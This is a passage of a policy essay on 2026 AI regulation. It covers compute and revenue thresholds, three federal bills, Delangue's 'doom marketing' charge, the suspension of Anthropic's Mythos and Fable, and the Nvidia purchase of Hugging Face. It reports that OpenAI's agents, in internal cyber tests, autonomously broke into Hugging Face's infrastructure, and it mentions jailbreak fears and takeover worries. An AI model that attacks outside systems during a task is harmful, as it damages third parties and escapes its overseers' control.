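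Training compute becomes a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities as developers learn to train models more efficiently. In 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it unlikely that GPT-4 could cause the critical harms SB 1047 addressed. But it did not rule out that better data and designs would one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of causing them. A law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would not apply to such a model.

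Lowering the threshold creates the problem that Hugging Face predicted in 2024. A threshold of 10^25 operations, the European figure, would cover more of these efficient models. It would also cover older, weaker models trained with as many operations, such as the Llama model that Meta published in 2024, because the number of operations does not show how well a developer used them.

A computing threshold becomes harder to set as training methods improve. Suppose better methods let developers reach a given capability with a third of the operations each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. At the price SB 1047 implied, its cost would fall from $100 million to $11 million, even if computing became no cheaper. A government would then have to lower the threshold, and soon regulate start-ups and university laboratories, or exempt models as capable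 as those it had originally thought dangerous. SB 1047's fixed cost test would have protected the start-ups, but it would also have left their equally capable models outside the bill.

Lawmakers could use revenue instead. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026, defined large frontier developers as those with gross revenue above $500 million, according to ArcaMax. If revenue alone decided who was covered, OpenAI and Anthropic could not escape the rules by training more efficiently. Start-ups would stay exempt, although a small company can also publish a dangerous model. A revenue test would also help Hugging Face less than it might seem, because big companies such as Meta and Nvidia publish some of the large open models that its users adapt.

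In 2023, Altman preferred to base the threshold for regulation on what a model can do. This addresses the danger directly, but someone has to test each model to find out whether it crosses the threshold. If every developer had to pay for full testing to prove itself exempt, the exemption would be worth little. It would be considerably cheaper to start with a basic test, free for small developers, and require full testing only if the results were worrying.

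### Three federal bills in 2026

Congress returned to these questions in 2026 with much stronger proposals. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) traced the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. This is good evidence that a company's warnings can influence policymakers, though Anthropic was describing a model it had already built.

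By 4 December there were three serious bills, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how much they would require.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, relying on independent organisations to check developers and setting no binding federal safety standards. Its first version, introduced in July, incorporated the frontier provisions of the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that its duties varied with the size of the developer. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. If the revised version keeps those tiers,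 it will put little burden on small developers.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. This is the licensing Altman asked for in 2023, and Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Of the three bills, it comes closest to the rule Delangue's allies warned about. Even with a high threshold, it would probably be harder on open models, because a closed developer can satisfy an examiner partly by promising to cut off users who misuse the model, and an open developer can't make that promise.

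The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company running one model on its own servers can watch for such actions and buy insurance. The same liability could ruin a publisher whose model has thousands of copies on other people's computers, unless the final text makes whoever runs the copy responsible.

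The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. The effect on competition would depend on how officials set the limit. A cap on the level of capability would hold back the leaders and let others catch up, but a cap on the rate of growth could stop a fast-improving newcomer from reaching them.

It is too early to say that large laboratories are seeking any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues report that Altman and Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", but this does not commit OpenAI to a licence or to evaluators in its offices. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. OpenAI's main argument against SB 1047 was that national rules should replace a patchwork of state ones. As they stand, these bills would subject it to a powerful federal regulator without the relief from state rules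 that it wanted.

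## Delangue on "doom marketing" in 2026

Delangue returned to the subject in June 2026, the month the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models. On 9 June he posted that concentration of power was the biggest risk in AI, much as he had told TIME three years earlier. On 17 June he posted about a New York Times essay against "doom trolling", a scornful name for frightening talk about AI. On 28 June he wrote that being regulated as "too dangerous" was the best marketing.

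He explained that last post on Bloomberg Technology the next day. According to a machine transcript of the broadcast, *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026), he said the leading laboratories had been "doing what we call doom marketing" for many years. He meant that they promote a model or a company by saying how dangerous its technology is. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, credits the columnist Brian Merchant with an earlier version of this idea, that executives exaggerate what AI can do, for good and ill, to attract investment and impress corporate and government customers.

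### What the government did about Mythos and Fable

Anthropic first offered Mythos to selected users. It then released Fable to the public, with the same underlying capabilities and more safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for all customers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

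The administration feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models (get round their safeguards). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

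Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that the Commerce Department had let Mythos return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but had kept the restrictions on Fable. These rules were in force when Delangue wrote his post. The department lifted the controls on both models two days later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department can restore the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments.

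OpenAI was also affected, limiting its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Altman complained that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". In June, President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to show their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

All of this affected two of the largest developers and required no new law. Still, Delangue had reason to worry about the precedent, because a publisher of open weights could not have obeyed such an order.

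### Transparency for the largest companies

When Bloomberg's interviewer asked whether the government had handled Anthropic correctly, Delangue said the government's conduct was "not unfair overall". Customers use a closed model through an API, an interface to the developer's servers, and he said the guardrails there make it hard to know what the model can really do. He thought it fair for the government to seek more transparency from "gigantic companies" that could bear this kind of regulation, but he objected to extending the same constraints to start-ups and universities, which don't have the same legal and policy staff.

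In 2023 he asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of models. He now accepts official scrutiny of the models themselves, as long as it applies only to the largest companies. He also comes closer to explaining how warnings lead to rules. In his account, companies that advertise danger invite regulation, which may then reach people who advertised nothing. *Clement Delangue*, an AI-assisted profile by the interview archive CEOInterviews.AI, reports that he has also warned that excessive government intervention could itself concentrate power. This is close to what LeCun and Ng argued, but without their accusation that companies are seeking the rules.

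The settlement over Fable partly supports his worry about rules spreading. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic hoped the framework would become the basis of "systematic rules for the whole industry". If lawmakers adopted it without exemptions, four very large companies would have drafted a standard for everyone else. Such a score would also favour closed models. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train its safeguards away, so an open model might score badly however little harm it could do. The framework supports Delangue's argument better than the marketing does, although it is only a proposal so far.

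### Whether danger sells

Being called too dangerous hurt Anthropic in June. It lost the use of its two most powerful models for more than two weeks while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove thought open hostility with the administration could obstruct the listing. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, before the order, so that valuation is not evidence that the order helped. Anthropic also did not act as if it welcomed the publicity, since it argued that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

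A sceptic could answer that Anthropic stresses a model's power at launch and plays it down once officials take the danger seriously. That would be a fair complaint about the company's messages, but it is different from saying that regulation helps sales. With Mythos, it is also hard to separate warning from advertising, because the model's ability to find software weaknesses is both the danger and the reason a security team would pay for it.

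Delangue's example was GPT-2, a language model that he thought OpenAI had called too dangerous to release "5 or 6 years ago". OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019, more than seven years before his remark, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, not because it feared human extinction. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory with no commercial product, and it released the full model for free that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

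But OpenAI did need money. It set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Publicity about a model too powerful to release may have helped raise those funds, though the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI withheld the model for that reason. The example better supports the weaker complaint that OpenAI overestimated the danger.

The fears were also older than the fundraising, and they were mixed with rivalry before there was anything to sell. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) write in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that OpenAI's founders started it in December 2015 because they thought commercial pressure would make Google neglect safety. MacCarthy and Beier quote an email from that year in which Altman told Musk that if the technology was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

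### The July attack and two readings of it

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure. A few days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had driven the attack during internal tests of their cyber capabilities (Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*).

Delangue concluded that defenders need open models. His staff tried to use closed models in their defence, but the guardrails blocked them, so they turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from China. *Has AI Gone Critical?* (Tang, 2026) reports his view that no company will solve AI safety behind closed doors, and that the solution is to put AI in the hands of every defender. Delangue later told the UN Security Council that the biggest risk was asymmetry, including "between attackers and defenders".

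The GLM episode is good evidence that a safeguard meant to stop attackers can also obstruct the people they attack. It is weaker evidence for publishing every strong model, since closed developers could give verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions. More openness would not have prevented this attack, which began inside a laboratory's test.

*Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) reports that Delangue told CNN the attack was a crime. He wanted OpenAI to commit $100 million in computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (Bolt, 2026) reports that by September he was arguing that existing cyber laws were probably sufficient to govern AI. But he has also called for compulsory disclosure of cyberattacks by AI agents and for liability laws covering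 autonomous agents, so he evidently sees some gaps in those laws.

One gap in the law is that the main federal computer-crime statute mostly covers deliberate break-ins, and OpenAI did not set out to attack Hugging Face. A civil suit would not face quite the same obstacle, but Novak took Delangue's answers as a hint that Hugging Face was too small to take on a frontier laboratory in court. Five weeks later, Nvidia valued Hugging Face at almost $13 billion. A smaller victim would find it even harder to use a law that it had to enforce at its own expense.

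MacCarthy and Beier draw nearly the opposite lesson. OpenAI had not released the models it was testing, so rules about release would not have applied. They therefore want the government to oversee how companies develop and test AI. They cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong. They don't expect laboratories to slow down voluntarily, because one that does so alone may permanently lose its place.

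Their diagnosis fits the July attack better than Delangue's does. It is also consistent with what he said in June, since the experiments took place at companies he considers large enough to regulate. His objection would be stronger if the same rules covered a university group studying agents built on a small open model, and any law on development would have to deal with that case.

### Why open models might deserve different rules

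In the Bloomberg interview, Delangue argued that open models should be treated differently because they are less capable, easier to test, and made by smaller organisations.

He said that the most dangerous abilities are concentrated in the frontier laboratories, and that most open models are smaller, specialised and "aren't really creating more risks". This is surely true of most of the three million models on his platform. But the rules discussed in Washington are aimed at the few strongest models, and a regulator can learn little about those from what most models can do. GLM 5.2 was good enough to help a company respond to a real attack by a frontier laboratory's agents. That doesn't make it the equal of Mythos, but a model that skilled in security could probably help an attacker too. If open models keep improving, they will reach abilities that only closed models have today, and an exemption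 based on their being behind would then have to end.

Delangue gives this gap less weight when discussing business. Turing Post, summarising a conversation with him, responded to the claim that open models are behind with the question "behind what system, for what task, and at what cost?" The two positions are compatible, because a model can be excellent at sorting invoices and useless for hacking. They are harder to reconcile for the strongest open models, which compete with closed ones on difficult work.

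Small, specialised models can also do harm. In a letter published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), a member asked Delangue what he would do about tools on Hugging Face that people had reportedly used to make sexual deepfakes of women and children, against the company's policies. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the European Commission was examining similar findings. These harms are unrelated to extinction, and a compute threshold would miss them.

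His point about testing is stronger, because anyone can examine an open model directly, without guardrails in the way. However, Bove reports that Anthropic has promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so that they can look for weaknesses. This gives them much of the same access without Anthropic publishing the weights. And if examiners find a serious fault in an open model after release, nobody can recall the model, as Matheny objected in 2023.

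Delangue described open source as an ecosystem of smaller organisations, in contrast to a couple of powerful companies. But the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face is Nvidia, which according to Huang has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets there. An exemption for all open models would cover Nvidia, but one for smaller organisations would not.

### The sale to Nvidia

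Nvidia announced on 3 September that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. This was about 86 times the company's annualised revenue and nearly three times its 2023 valuation, according to figures in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). Huang promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and support competing clouds and chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Stanciuc explains that the last promise matters because Hugging Face also works with hardware that competes with Nvidia's, and this neutrality is a large part of its appeal. Huang's announcement did not name any outside body that could hold Nvidia to these promises.

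The sale is in tension with what Delangue had been saying. *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) is a July podcast episode from Andreessen Horowitz about the future of the industry. The firm summarised his view as "not consolidation" but competition being essential. About six weeks later, he had agreed to sell to Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Huang said that Delangue had approached Nvidia. Delangue said that the company wanted more resources and scale for open-source AI, and that its team would continue to run it independently.

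Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep open models plentiful, because more people running their own models means more demand for chips. It has much less reason to make a rival's chips equally convenient. CNBC's introduction to its March interview with Delangue, *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on what Nvidia's open-source power grab* (2026), described Nvidia's strategy as giving away software and making money from what it runs on. Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*, saw the purchase as a step towards dominance in software as well as infrastructure.

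None of this refutes the case against concentration, since open models could still weaken the hold of OpenAI and Anthropic even if a chip company owns the site that distributes them. But power would then be concentrating in a different part of the industry, with Delangue's help. He also has a larger conflict of interest than before, because rules that discourage people from publishing models would now also hurt the buyer, Nvidia, whose business gains from those models. Once Nvidia owns it, Hugging Face can hardly argue that it lacks the lawyers to comply with such rules.

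Some proposals would affect the platform directly. In June the think tank CEPS (2026) suggested that the EU treat sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face as a "chokepoint" for dangerous models and give them corresponding legal duties. When Delangue warns that rules would burden start-ups and universities, he is also speaking for his own company, which they might burden too.

### Amodei's essay and an estimate near zero

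The warnings grew stronger in September. Jacob Coxon left a research job at Anthropic and wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that assessed the attack on Hugging Face, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

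On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to pace the frontier, or slow the growth of their models' capabilities until methods of control catch up. Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the idea. The programmer Armin Ronacher praised the essay for describing a plausible danger, persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers). But Ronacher (2026) opposed the essay's conclusion in *P(doom)*, and worried more about what AI would do to everyone outside the companies that sell closed models.

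Marketing might explain some of what Amodei and Altman say, but it does not explain the warnings from Cotra, who has no model to sell, or Coxon, who had just quit a job at a company that does. The academics who signed the extinction statement in 2023 were in a similar position. Barrett mentions another explanation from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who traces the executives' outlook to unusual ideas that circulate in Silicon Valley. On that view, the executives believe what they say, though Newport also thinks the belief conveniently relieves them of responsibility.

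Barrett shares much of Delangue's suspicion that doom is a sales pitch, but disagrees that it brings on regulation. He calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and helps hold off government oversight. He argues that if Amodei thinks the industry should slow down, Anthropic could start by slowing its own work. Barrett wants Congress to pass rules.

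Delangue said at a WIRED event in Miami on 5 November that the chance of AI causing human extinction was close to zero, according to Sina's Chinese-language report *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026). He thought the more realistic risk came from a few companies developing frontier models in secret, and that letting more developers build, inspect and improve models in public would reduce it.

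Amodei has put his own figure at 10 to 25 per cent. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, because *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) treats Amodei's figure as the chance of extinction, while Ronacher describes it as the chance of "something bad happening". Wright's complaint that such figures are guesses presented as science applies equally to an estimate near zero.

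The estimate still matters to Delangue's argument. In 2023 he could object to concentrated power without taking a position on extinction. If the chance of extinction is close to zero, a rule that exists only to prevent extinction has almost no benefit to justify its cost to small developers. If the chance is anywhere near 10 per cent, the rule could be justified even at a heavy cost to start-ups, and Delangue would need to show that it would not make anyone safer.
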